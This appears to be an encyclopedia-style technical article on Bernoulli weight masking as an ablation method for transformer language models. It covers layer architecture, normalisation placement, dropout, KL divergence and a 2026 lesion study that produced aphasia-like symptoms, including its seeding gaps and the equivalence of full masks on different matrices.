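# Bernoulli masking of transformer layers: random weight deletion as an ablation method

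## Background: transformer layers, ablation and random masks

Bernoulli masking is a method for damaging a trained neural network by a controlled amount. A researcher picks one of the network's weight matrices (grids of numbers learned in training), sets each entry to zero with a chosen probability, leaves the rest unchanged, and observes what the network can no longer do. The name comes from the Bernoulli variable, which models a single toss of a biased coin, because a separate toss decides whether each weight is deleted. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest application of the method to language models, and damaged five models of about a billion weights each. The effect of deleting a weight depends on which matrix it was in, so this section begins with the layer that contains the matrices.

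### One token's path through a layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, the list has 2,048 entries and passes through 16 layers. Each layer contains two blocks, attention and a feed-forward block (often "MLP", for multilayer perceptron). Neither block overwrites the vector. Each one computes an update and adds it:

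$$h = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = h + \text{MLP}(h)$$

Here $x$ is the vector that enters the layer and $h$ is the vector after attention has added its output. These two formulas leave out the normalisation steps, which are described below. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes a whole network as a starting vector plus one attention output and one MLP output per layer. Because each block only adds to a token's vector, the vector still reaches the next layer when a block contributes nothing. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

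Attention moves information between positions in the text, and it uses four matrices. From the vector $u_i$ at position $i$ the model computes a query, $q_i = W_Q u_i$. From that position and every earlier one it computes a key, $k_t = W_K u_t$, and a value, $v_t = W_V u_t$. It then compares the query with each key, converts the scores to weights with a softmax, and sums the values under those weights:

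$$\ell_{i,t} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_t}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad \alpha_{i,t} = \frac{e^{\ell_{i,t}}}{\sum_{r \le i} e^{\ell_{i,r}}}, \qquad \text{Attention}_i = W_O \sum_{t \le i} \alpha_{i,t}\, v_t$$

The number $d_h$ is the length of a query. Query and Key determine only how much weight each position receives, while Value and Output determine what the model carries over from it. The model runs this computation in many parallel units called heads, and Output acts on all the heads' results laid end to end. The configuration file for Llama 3.2 1B on Hugging Face lists 32 query heads of 64 numbers each but only 8 heads for keys and values, so four query heads share each key and value, an arrangement called grouped-query attention. The model also rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, which involves no trained weights.

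The feed-forward block works on one token at a time. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) gives the formula for a Llama-style model:

$$\text{MLP}(u) = W_{\text{down}}\left[\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}u) \odot W_{\text{up}}u\right]$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\text{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. In Llama 3.2 1B, Up expands the vector from 2,048 entries to 8,192. Gate produces 8,192 multipliers that amplify or suppress those entries, and Down compresses the product back to 2,048 so that the model can add it to the stream. Google's Gemma models use a function similar to SiLU in the same place, in a block called GeGLU (*Gemma*, 2024).

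These seven matrices are the components of a layer. Their sizes in Llama 3.2 1B follow from the configuration file:

| Component | Block | Rows × columns | Weights per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Attention | 2,048 × 2,048 | 4.2 million |
| Key | Attention | 512 × 2,048 | 1.0 million |
| Value | Attention | 512 × 2,048 | 1.0 million |
| Output | Attention | 2,048 × 2,048 | 4.2 million |
| Gate | Feed-forward | 8,192 × 2,048 | 16.8 million |
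| Up | Feed-forward | 8,192 × 2,048 | 16.8 million |
| Down | Feed-forward | 2,048 × 8,192 | 16.8 million |

The feed-forward block holds about 83% of the layer's weights. At any mask rate, a mask on Gate deletes sixteen times as many weights as a mask on Key. The configuration also omits bias terms, the constants that some networks add after each multiplication, so each matrix's output is only a weighted sum of its inputs.

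### Where the models normalise

The formulas so far leave out a step that rescales vectors on their way through the layer. Root-mean-square normalisation, or RMSNorm, divides a vector $z$ of $d$ entries by their typical size and multiplies each entry by a trained gain $g_j$:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(z)_j = g_j\,\frac{z_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} z_k^2 + \epsilon}}$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Unlike the older layer normalisation, RMSNorm rescales a vector without re-centring it, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. Doubling or halving every entry of $z$ leaves the result practically unchanged. A norm directly after a lesioned matrix therefore cancels any uniform shrinkage of the matrix's output and passes on only the change in the output's direction.

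Roll and colleagues took their five models from three families (Llama 3.2, Google DeepMind's Gemma 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2), and these put their norms in different places:

| Family | Attention step | Norm on queries and keys |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | $h = x + \text{Attention}(\text{RMSNorm}(x))$ | No |
| Gemma 3 | $h = x + \text{RMSNorm}(\text{Attention}(\text{RMSNorm}(x)))$ | Yes |
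| OLMo 2 | $h = x + \text{RMSNorm}(\text{Attention}(x))$ | Yes |

The feed-forward step follows the same pattern in each family.

We can safely infer the norm placement in Llama 3.2 from earlier Llama models. *LLaMA* (2023) describes a norm on the input of each block, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports no significant departure from that architecture, and *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) describes Llama 3 the same way. The Llama 3.2 configuration file names the generic Llama architecture and includes an RMSNorm constant.

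Gemma 3 has norms before and after each attention and feed-forward block. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes this as "post-norm and pre-norm with RMSNorm" and also lists a norm on queries and keys, which replaced an earlier method of capping attention scores. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) removes these norms one group at a time and confirms that the model has them after attention, after the feed-forward block, and on the queries and keys.

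In OLMo 2, the blocks take the residual stream as input without normalizing it, and the norm is applied to their outputs. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, combined this change with normalizing queries and keys because the two together made training more stable; neither worked well alone. Their report gives the feed-forward equation once with $\text{MLP}(x)$ and once with $\text{MLP}(h)$. The second version matches the order of operations in the preceding OLMo model and is almost certainly the intended one.

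"Post-norm" can be misleading here because its older meaning is normalising the stream itself, after the addition. Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 normalise only the update, before the addition.

Norms on queries and keys also come in two versions. Common implementations compute a separate scale for each head (*QK-Normed MLA*, 2026), while OLMo 2 computes one scale for the whole query or key vector, according to *SwiftQK* (Kim, Han and Kim, 2026). Both versions bound the attention scores however large the raw queries and keys grow, which is the reason *IMU-1* (2026) gives for using such norms. They also keep the scores from shrinking merely because the raw vectors do, as happens when Query or Key is masked.

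### Ablation and the inference it supports

Ablation, or lesioning, means disabling part of a trained network to see how its behaviour changes. The simplest form, zero-ablation, replaces the part's weights or output with zeros; other forms use different values. The network is not retrained afterwards, so that any loss in performance remains. This distinguishes ablation from pruning; the model card for Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, for example, describes training after pruning to recover performance.

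If removing part of a model changes a behaviour, that part was contributing to the behaviour in that model, with those prompts and that way of generating text. For example, if a model can no longer name capital cities after a matrix is removed, the matrix was contributing to those answers. It might store the capitals, or it might only prepare an input that a later layer needs.

The reverse inference, that a layer is unimportant if removing it has little effect, is much weaker, and McGrath and colleagues have the clearest evidence of why. They ablated attention layers, one at a time, in a language model with 7 billion weights while it completed factual statements. For each layer they measured how much the layer's own output raised the score of the model's top-ranked next token, and how far that score fell when they ablated the layer. In most layers the fall was smaller than the layer's own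 contribution, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, layer 20 raised the same token's score by more than before and made up part of the fall. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect. An ablation therefore measures the total effect of a removal, including how later layers respond, and this can be small even when the layer's direct effect is large.

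A lesion can also put a network into internal states that never arose in training. The network's output may then reflect the unfamiliar state as much as the missing part, so Roll and colleagues treat a lesion's results as "a controlled stress test", not as a measure of what the part normally does.

Researchers deleted neural network connections at random before transformers existed. In *Lesioning an attractor network* (1991), Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice did this to a small network that mapped written words to meanings. (An attractor network is one whose activity settles, over several steps, into one of a set of stable patterns.) Its errors resembled those of people with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which someone may read a word aloud as a different word with a related meaning. In *Deep dyslexia* (1993), David Plaut and Shallice showed that inferring function from damage can be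 misleading. They applied graded damage to a network and got crossed deficits, where one lesion harms ability A more than ability B and another lesion does the opposite. Neuropsychologists had long paid special attention to this pattern because it suggests that A and B depend on separate modules, but this network had no such modules.

Both networks were small, and researchers had designed them to model particular human data. Nobody designs a general-purpose language model to resemble a patient, so a similarity between its errors and a patient's would be more surprising and harder to explain.

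### Bernoulli variables and dropout

Deleting connections at random calls for a rule about chance, and the simplest rule is an independent coin toss for each weight. A Bernoulli variable $M$ equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 with probability $1-p$. Its mean is $1 \cdot p + 0 \cdot (1-p) = p$. Since $0^2 = 0$ and $1^2 = 1$, the square $M^2$ is the same variable as $M$ and also has mean $p$, so the variance is

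$$\text{Var}(M) = E[M^2] - E[M]^2 = p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

In a Bernoulli mask, $M = 1$ keeps a weight and $M = 0$ deletes it. The mask rate $s$ is the probability of deletion, so the retention probability is $p = 1-s$. Each mask entry has mean $1-s$ and variance $s(1-s)$. The variance is 0.1875 at $s = 0.25$ and $s = 0.75$, peaks at 0.25 when $s = 0.5$, and is zero at $s = 1$, where every weight is deleted.

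The deleted fraction of a matrix's $n$ weights has standard deviation $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$. For the 4.2 million weights of a Query matrix at $s = 0.5$, this is about 0.02 percentage points. Two random draws at the same rate therefore delete almost exactly the same number of weights, but not the same set of weights.

Engineers already knew random masks from dropout, a training technique. At each training step, dropout draws a fresh Bernoulli mask over some of the network's activations (the numbers that flow through it, not its weights) and zeroes each of them with probability $s$. This discourages the network from depending on any single unit. Dropout also divides the surviving activations by $1-s$. An activation $a$ then has expected value $(1-s) \cdot a/(1-s) = a$, the same as without the mask, so engineers can simply switch the masking off after training.

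The experiment applies a lesion mask to a trained network, which does not adapt to it, and uses the same random draw for every prompt. A network trained with dropout has already run with parts missing, but current language models are often trained without it. For example, the Llama 3.2 1B configuration sets attention dropout to zero. Dropout would also be a natural explanation for the Hydra effect, but McGrath and colleagues found the effect in a model trained without dropout.

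### KL divergence

A mask rate records what the researcher did to the weights. It does not record how much the model's computation changed as a result. That second quantity is the lesion's dose, and a common way to measure it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the intact model's next-token probabilities, $P$, and the damaged model's, $Q$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

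The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. It weights each token by the intact model's probability, so it grows fastest when the damaged model gives low probability to tokens that the intact model gave high probability. For example, if the vocabulary has two tokens and the intact model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the damaged model gives 0.5 to each, the divergence is 0.37 with natural logarithms. With $P$ and $Q$ swapped, it is 0.51. Because the measure is not symmetric, two figures are comparable only if they were computed in the same direction.

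A small divergence also doesn't guarantee that the text stays the same. Lesion experiments often use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable token. If damage changes the probabilities of two tokens from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the divergence is below 0.001, but the model outputs a different token and generates all later tokens from a different context. If damage changes them from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.60 and 0.40, the divergence is 0.46, but the output token stays the same.

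## Drawing a mask and applying it at one layer

Roll and colleagues damage one matrix at a time. They choose a model, a layer, one of the seven components and a mask rate $s$, and they call this combination a lesion condition. For each condition their program runs five steps:

1. Copy the chosen weight matrix $W$ and store the copy.
2. Draw a mask $M$ of the same shape, with $M_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(1-s)$ independently for every entry.
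3. Replace $W$ with $\widetilde{W} = W \odot M$.
4. Generate an answer to each prompt with the damaged model.
5. Put the stored copy of $W$ back.

A matrix with six weights is enough to show the third step:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.3 & 0.5 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix} \odot \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.9 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

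The mask deletes two weights and leaves the other four at their trained values. Every other matrix in the model is unchanged, including the other six in the same layer.

The program restores the weights even if generation crashes, because otherwise the damage would carry over into the next condition. It also marks a crashed generation as a failure, because a blank entry could later be mistaken for an answer without symptoms.

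### The experiment

The five models are the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B and OLMo 2 1B, and the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B. Instruction-tuned models have had further training to follow requests. The mask rates are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A rate of 0 leaves the model intact and gives the baseline, and a rate of 1 deletes the whole matrix, so the mask is random only at the three rates in between.

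Gemma has 26 layers and the other four models have 16 each, for a total of 90. With seven components and four nonzero rates, the full grid has $90 \times 7 \times 4 = 2{,}520$ lesions. Roll and colleagues report 2,528, which is eight more.

Each damaged model answers 20 prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery, a written test that Roll and others published in 2025. Aphasia is a language impairment caused by brain damage. The model must write connected text for five prompts, such as an account of a first job, repeat a word or sentence exactly for five, answer yes-or-no questions for five, such as whether one cuts grass with an axe, and pick the right word from six for the other five. The models use greedy decoding and generate at most 80 tokens per answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each answer and marks 21 symptoms as present or absent, including invented words, unclear meaning and drifting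 off topic.

This produced 112,426 scored outputs from lesioned models. Some of them repeat the same prompt under the same condition, and 44,527 remain after removing the duplicates. That is about 17.6 per lesion, so some lesions lack answers to some of the 20 prompts. (The paper's section on limitations gives the number of prompts as 19.)

The experiment samples less randomness than the number of outputs suggests. It draws one mask for each combination of model, layer, component and partial deletion rate, and uses that mask for every answer in the condition. Three quarters of the lesions are partial, so the results for partial masks rest on roughly 1,900 draws.

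### One fixed mask or a new one on every pass

The mask formula is older than its use for lesions. DropConnect, a 2013 variant of dropout, multiplies a layer's weights by a Bernoulli mask during training, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the same formula for it, $w' = m \odot w$. DropConnect draws a new mask at every training step, while Roll and colleagues draw one for their lesion experiment and keep it for the whole condition.

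Dropout is normally off after training, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that under controlled conditions the same input then gives the same probabilities. Researchers switch dropout back on mostly to estimate uncertainty. They run the same input many times with different masks and treat disagreement between the runs as a sign of model uncertainty. This method is called Monte Carlo dropout when the masks apply to activations and Monte Carlo DropConnect when they apply to weights. The benchmark in *probly* (2026) runs both with 100 passes per input and a mask rate of 0.5.

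In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) used Monte Carlo dropout to compare the robustness of 19 small transformers, with about 4 million to 355 million parameters. They trained each model to judge whether an answer or a continuation was right, and tested it on 100 items of factual recall and 100 of common-sense reasoning. They set the dropout rate separately for attention and for the feed-forward block, in five combinations: no dropout, 0.1 in both, 0.6 in attention and 0.1 in the feed-forward block, the reverse, and 0.6 in both. They then ran each model on the test items 100 times with independent masks. The mean of the 100 accuracies measures performance under damage, and their standard deviation measures stability.

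With a new mask on each pass, an activation that is missing on one pass is usually back on the next, so the damage acts as noise. The difference from a fixed mask would be even larger in text generation, where a model runs one pass per token, so an 80-token answer would come from 80 differently damaged models. A fixed mask removes the same weights at every token of every answer. If the model then fails at repetition but still answers questions, the same set of missing weights accounts for both results. The damaged model is also deterministic, so a researcher can store, rerun and examine it.

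With a fixed mask, an unusual draw affects all 20 answers in the same direction, and this cannot be detected from that condition alone. The standard deviation from Caiado and Hahsler's procedure would not measure how much results vary between fixed masks, because standard dropout draws separate mask entries for each text in a batch. The 200 answers in one pass therefore do not share a mask, and lucky and unlucky draws partly cancel. A hundred fixed masks, each applied to all 200 items, would usually give a wider spread of accuracies.

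One intermediate choice is variational dropout, which *PerNodeDrop* (2025) describes. It keeps one mask for all the steps of a sequence and draws another for the next sequence. In *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026) had the intact model write an answer, then scored that answer under 40 different masks, holding each mask from the first token to the last. This suits their aim of finding out whether a particular answer depends on a few pathways, but it would not show what a damaged model writes, because the damaged versions never generate text.

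### Why the surviving weights keep their size

Roll and colleagues omit dropout's division by $1-s$ because they want a lesion, not an unbiased estimate of the intact model's output. Rescaling would multiply each surviving weight by four at $s = 0.75$, adding a second intervention to the deletion, and would require dividing by zero at $s = 1$.

Without rescaling, a partial mask removes particular connections and also shrinks the matrix's output on average, and either could change the model's behaviour. Roll and colleagues acknowledge this for Query and Key, where smaller attention scores change how evenly the model spreads its attention. Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 cancel much of the shrinkage by normalising queries and keys, which Llama 3.2 does not do. The same mask rate is therefore a somewhat different intervention in different model families. Running identical masks with and without rescaling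 would separate the two effects.

Kim and colleagues do not rescale either, because studies that prune attention heads do not, and because a constant factor common to all 40 masks cannot by itself make the masked models' predictions disagree. The second reason is sound for comparing masked models with each other, but not for lesion studies, which compare a masked model with an intact one that has no such factor.

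### Masking weights, units, heads or layers

Each Bernoulli draw can apply to a single weight or to a much larger group of weights, and this choice affects how the damage spreads and how predictable its amount is.

Masking individual weights spreads the damage thinly across a matrix. Each entry of a query in Llama 3.2 1B is a weighted sum of 2,048 inputs. At $s = 0.5$, the mask removes about 1,024 of them, with a standard deviation of 23, and removes a different set of about the same size from the next entry. Every entry therefore keeps some of its inputs, and every input still contributes to some entries. Masking larger parts, such as whole columns, concentrates the loss. *Know Where To Drop Your Weights* (2020) describes ordinary dropout as a weight mask that deletes entire columns, since zeroing an activation has the same effect as deleting every weight that multiplies it.

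In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) altered hidden units in LLaVA 1.6, which names objects in pictures. The model represents each token with 5,120 numbers, and a unit is one of those positions. Selecting a unit affects a row or column in each of the layer's seven matrices, as well as a gain in the normalisation step. They chose between 10% and 100% of the units in one layer at random and multiplied each affected weight by $1 + \epsilon$ instead of deleting it, where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2.0. Noise this strong reverses the sign of 18% to 31% of the affected weights, so it is not a milder form of deletion.

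The same group explains its preference for noise in a later study, *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026), arguing that noise preserves the statistical structure of the activations, allows finely graded damage and works layer by layer. Bernoulli masks share the last two advantages, since $s$ can take any value and each mask applies to one layer. The first points to a difference between the methods, because noise leaves each weight's average value unchanged while an unrescaled mask lowers it.

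Some researchers select larger units by rank instead of at random. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, disabled groups of feed-forward neurons or whole experts (the alternative feed-forward blocks among which some models distribute their tokens). They scored each unit's link to a type of aphasia, then lesioned the top-scoring share by either setting the units' outputs to zero or overwriting their weights with new random values. Both kinds of damage last, as with a fixed Bernoulli mask, but an overwritten unit still produces output, which is now meaningless.

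Masks can also be applied to attention heads, which are larger still. Kim and colleagues masked each of the 32 heads in one layer with probability 0.15, just before the Output matrix combines the heads' results. In Llama 3.2 1B, the same operation would delete a block of 64 neighbouring columns of Output for each masked head. This removes the head's contribution without changing the attention weights, whereas a Bernoulli mask on Query slightly changes the attention weights of every head.

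Some evidence suggests that the size of the deleted unit affects how a model fails. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searches for lesions that make a model's text resemble that of people with aphasia without reducing it to gibberish. A search over heads succeeded in 38 of 42 settings, and a search over weights succeeded in 25. Both searches were targeted, but they ranked their candidates differently, so the gap may not be due to size alone. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that scattered and concentrated deletions have the same effect.

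Whole layers are the largest units to mask. Random masks are useful when there are too many parts to test one by one, but a model with 16 layers has few enough to test individually. McGrath and colleagues, for example, ablated attention layers one at a time.

### How closely a draw matches its mask rate

The standard deviation of the deleted share, $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$, is tiny for a matrix with millions of weights, but it grows as the parts become larger and fewer. The table compares parts of four sizes, and the figures after ± are one standard deviation. The first row is a Gate matrix of Gemma 3 1B, which has about 8 million weights, since Roll and colleagues count 103.5 million in 13 layers:

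| One toss decides the fate of | Number of tosses | Deleted at $s = 0.5$ | Standard deviation of the deleted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weight in a Gemma Gate matrix | 8 million | 4 million ± 1,414 | 0.02 percentage points |
| A hidden unit in LLaVA 1.6 | 5,120 | 2,560 ± 36 | 0.7 percentage points |
| A head in a layer with 32 heads | 32 | 16 ± 2.8 | 8.8 percentage points |
| A layer in a 16-layer model | 16 | 8 ± 2 | 12.5 percentage points |

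Even in a Gemma Key matrix, which has only about 0.3 million weights, the fraction of weights deleted stays within about 0.1 percentage points of the masking rate (one standard deviation). So if two weight masks at the same rate have different effects, the cause is which weights they delete, not how many.

With 32 heads this no longer holds. About one draw in twenty deletes 10 or fewer heads or 22 or more, so comparing two draws can amount to comparing light damage with heavy damage. At the rate of 0.15 that Kim and colleagues used, a mask removes 4.8 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 2.0. Rescaling by a constant would not remove this variation.

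Fixing the count in advance keeps it from varying between draws. *Stability as a Liability* (2026) gives both versions in one algorithm. The first decides at random, independently for each weight, whether to keep it, and the second keeps an exact number of weights chosen at random. The picture-naming study also used a fixed count, selecting 512 of the 5,120 units in every draw at 10%. The two versions are practically equivalent for weight masks, but for heads an exact count is better whenever the aim is to compare draws at equal severity.

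### Seeds and the missing record

A computer draws a mask with a pseudorandom number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Anyone with the seed and the same software and hardware can rebuild a mask of 8 million entries, so nobody needs to store the mask.

The program that Roll and colleagues released computes a seed for each condition from the model, component, layer, mask rate, type of ablation and a user-supplied base seed. Repeating a condition therefore repeats its mask. The program also records the base seed, the mask's seed and the device. The device matters because PyTorch can produce different random numbers from the same seed on different hardware.

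Because the random numbers depend on the mask rate, the masks for $s = 0.25$ and $s = 0.5$ on the same matrix are separate draws. A weight deleted at the lower rate may survive at the higher one, so a comparison between the two reflects both the change in rate and the change in draw. Nested masks would avoid this. The program would draw one number $u$ between 0 and 1 for each weight, use it at every rate, and delete the weight whenever $u < s$, so that a higher rate deletes everything a lower rate does and more.

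The main experiment ran before the program logged seeds for each condition. Roll and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that its partial masks can be reconstructed exactly. The full masks are unaffected, as are the smaller follow-up experiments, whose seeds were recorded.

Despite the gap, others can still check the published statistics, because the generated texts and their symptom scores are available and another model could rescore the texts. But no one can go back to a particular partial lesion to see what it did inside the network. Roll and colleagues had this problem when they measured how far lesions shifted the next-token probabilities in two of the models. They drew partial masks with new seeds and compared the results with symptom scores from the original run, so the measured disturbance and the symptoms for a partial lesion may come from different masks.

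## The full mask: removing a whole matrix

At a mask rate of 1, every draw is a matrix of zeros, whatever the seed:

$$\widetilde{W} = W \odot M = W \odot 0 = 0$$

Roll and colleagues sometimes call this a "100% Bernoulli mask", but they treat it as deterministic. It is the same operation as zero-ablation, which sets every weight in the matrix to zero. Because no randomness is involved, simple algebra gives the exact effect of a full mask on its layer.

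### Seven matrices, three lesions

In a layer without bias terms, the seven full masks have only three different effects. All five models in the main experiment have such layers. *OLMo* (2024) describes the first OLMo models, which omit every bias to make training more stable, as LLaMA did. Walsh and colleagues kept that choice for OLMo 2. The standard implementation of Gemma 3 has no biases in these matrices either.

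Take Query first. If $W_Q = 0$, every query is $q_i = W_Q u_i = 0$. Normalising a zero vector leaves it at zero, because the constant $\epsilon$ keeps the denominator positive, and rotating it changes nothing. Every attention score is then zero, and the softmax gives each of the $i$ visible positions the same weight:

$$\ell_{i,t} = \frac{0 \cdot k_t}{\sqrt{d_h}} = 0, \qquad \alpha_{i,t} = \frac{e^0}{\sum_{r \le i} e^0} = \frac{1}{i}, \qquad \text{Attention}_i = W_O\,\frac{1}{i}\sum_{t \le i} v_t$$

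Removing Key gives the same result, since $q_i \cdot 0$ is also zero. In both cases the layer still passes information between positions, but it can no longer give some positions more weight than others. At the fiftieth token, each visible token contributes 2% of the average, whether it is the subject of the sentence or a comma. In the first layer, where a value depends only on the token at its position, shuffling the earlier tokens would not change the average. In later layers, the values can carry some information about word order from earlier layers.

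Most layers of Gemma 3 attend only to a window of recent tokens, so "visible" there means inside the window. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* gives a span of 1,024 tokens for these layers, far more than the short prompts and 80-token answers in this experiment. The placement of the norms matters more than the window. An average of many vectors that point in different directions is usually short. Llama 3.2 adds this short update to the stream unchanged, while Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 first rescale it to a normal size, so the same lesion leaves a weaker attention update in Llama.

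Earlier studies had also switched off selection this way. *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines)* (2019) filled the Query and Key matrices of one layer of BERT, an early transformer, with zeros and replaced Value with the identity matrix, so that each head averaged its inputs evenly. With this uniform attention, the output of most deep layers predicted recorded brain activity less well, but the output of shallow layers predicted it better for contexts of up to 25 words. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, zeroed Query and Key in single heads of two small Pythia language models. They chose heads that attended from an ambiguous word, such as "lamb", to the word that settled its meaning, such as "marinated". The lesions made the models worse at separating the two meanings, especially the smaller model.

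Removing Value, unlike removing Query or Key, leaves the attention weights unchanged. But every vector they multiply is zero, so the weighted sum is zero and stays zero after Output is applied. Removing Output also gives zero, whatever the heads compute. In both cases the attention update is zero and $h = x$.

Zeroing Gate, Up or Down makes the feed-forward update zero, so $x_{\text{next}} = h$. With Gate zeroed, all 8,192 multipliers in Llama 3.2 1B are zero, because $\text{SiLU}(0) = 0/(1+e^0) = 0$, and they cancel Up's output. With Up zeroed, the multipliers are applied to zeros, and with Down zeroed, the product is discarded. The same holds for Gemma, whose activation function is also zero at zero. Some older networks use a plain sigmoid for the gate, which equals one half at zero, so zeroing Gate there would halve Up's output instead of deleting it.

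Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 normalise each update before adding it, but RMSNorm has a gain and no bias, so a zero update remains zero.

| Matrix set to zero | Effect on the layer |
|---|---|
| Query or Key | Attention passes on an even average over the visible positions |
| Value or Output | The layer adds no attention update |
| Gate, Up or Down | The layer adds no feed-forward update |

The number of weights in a removed matrix doesn't predict the damage. In Llama 3.2 1B, Query has four times as many weights as Key, yet removing Query produces exactly the same function as removing Key.

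The grouping also depends on each matrix having only one function. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes models that, in all but the two smallest versions, reuse keys as values in the layers that attend to the whole text. Zeroing the shared matrix in those layers would remove the values as well as the scores, so a Key lesion would delete the attention update instead of making the attention weights equal.

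Only an exact zero makes the lesions within a group identical. Roll and colleagues repeated some Gemma 3 lesions at mask rates of 0.75 and 1, replacing weights with averages instead of zeros. When they used the mean of the whole matrix, the norm of the replacement values was about 0.2% of the norm of the original weights, and KL divergence differed from the zeroing result by a median of about 2%. With row or column means, the difference was larger and the generated text changed more, especially under full masks. Gemma 3's normalization layers could contribute to this, because they leave a zero update at zero but enlarge a tiny nonzero update to a normal size. Tiny replacement weights may therefore still have a noticeable effect on the stream.

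### Comparing the algebra with the results

If the derivation is right, full masks on Gate and Up should produce identical text. Roll and colleagues report one comparison that bears on this. They lesioned layers 0 to 12 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B (they number layers from 0) and gave the model the 20 prompts:

| Component and mask rate | Mean length in words | Distinct words ÷ all words | Answers with any symptom |
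|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, 0.75 | 22.1 | 0.365 | 100% |
| Up, 0.75 | 40.7 | 0.309 | 100% |
| Gate, 1 | 1.0 | 0.050 | 90% |
| Up, 1 | 1.0 | 0.050 | 90% |

At a masking rate of 0.75, lesions to Up give answers almost twice as long as lesions to the other component. At a masking rate of 1, every figure is the same for both components, as the algebra requires, including the rate of repetition, stock phrases and off-topic answers, which is 0.617.

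The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. With 20 one-word answers, a ratio of 0.050 means that the model gave the same answer to every prompt, and Roll and colleagues describe these answers as punctuation only. Two different lesions could both be severe enough to cause this. A lesion to one layer would be a better test because it leaves more varied text. Roll and colleagues released the generated answers, so anyone can compare full masks on Gate, Up and Down in the same layer of the same model. The three sets of answers should match word for word under greedy decoding. Their symptom marks should match too, because the scoring program stores Gemini's responses for reuse.

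The sample outputs might seem to contradict the grouping. For these examples, the same Gemma model had to describe a scene in which a boy is pushing a girl. The intact model invented details, such as a small blue toy in the girl's hand. Three full masks gave very different answers:

| Matrix removed | Layer | Start of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Key | 12 | "The boy is pushing the girl. The boy is pushing the girl." |
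| Gate | 0 | "the. the. the. the." |
| Up | 8 | "The girl is the girl. She has a thing." |

Removing Gate from layer 0 produced the string of "the", and removing Up from layer 8 produced the sentences about a thing. This difference comes from depth alone, because removing either matrix from the same layer would have produced the same output. With Key removed from layer 12, the model kept its grammar but copied the prompt in a loop. Removing Query from that layer would have produced the same loop, but removing Value or Output might not have.

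### What full masks cannot distinguish

The main experiment covers 90 layers across its five models, so a complete set of full masks has $90 \times 7 = 630$ lesions, of which only $90 \times 3 = 270$ are distinct. Any true difference in behaviour between Gate, Up and Down, between Query and Key, or between Value and Output must therefore come from the partial masks. The averages could also differ slightly if some answers are missing for one component but not for another.

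Roll and colleagues find that Down lesions cause the most symptoms overall, and they suggest that this may be because Down writes the feed-forward update into the residual stream. But fully masking Gate or Up deletes the same update, so Down's role makes no difference under a full mask. If the excess is real, it comes from lesions that leave part of the matrix intact. They also observe that Gate lesions often reduce answers to punctuation or repeated function words. Under a full mask, this effect can't be unique to Gate, because removing Up or Down in the same layers would produce it too.

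Roll and colleagues observe that Query and Key lesions have similar effects, as do Value and Output lesions, and that this matches what the matrices compute. In the quarter of conditions that use full masks, the two lesions in each pair must have identical effects for mathematical reasons, even in a model with random weights. Averages over all four mask rates include these identical results, which makes the effects within each pair look more alike. Only the partial masks can show whether damage to Query resembles damage to Key for any other reason.

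Roll and colleagues also compared the model's internal states before and after lesions using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two sets of states are arranged. Gate and Up lesions gave nearly the same results at the one layer examined. With full masks, this agreement would be guaranteed, so it could not show that Gate and Up have similar functions in the intact model.

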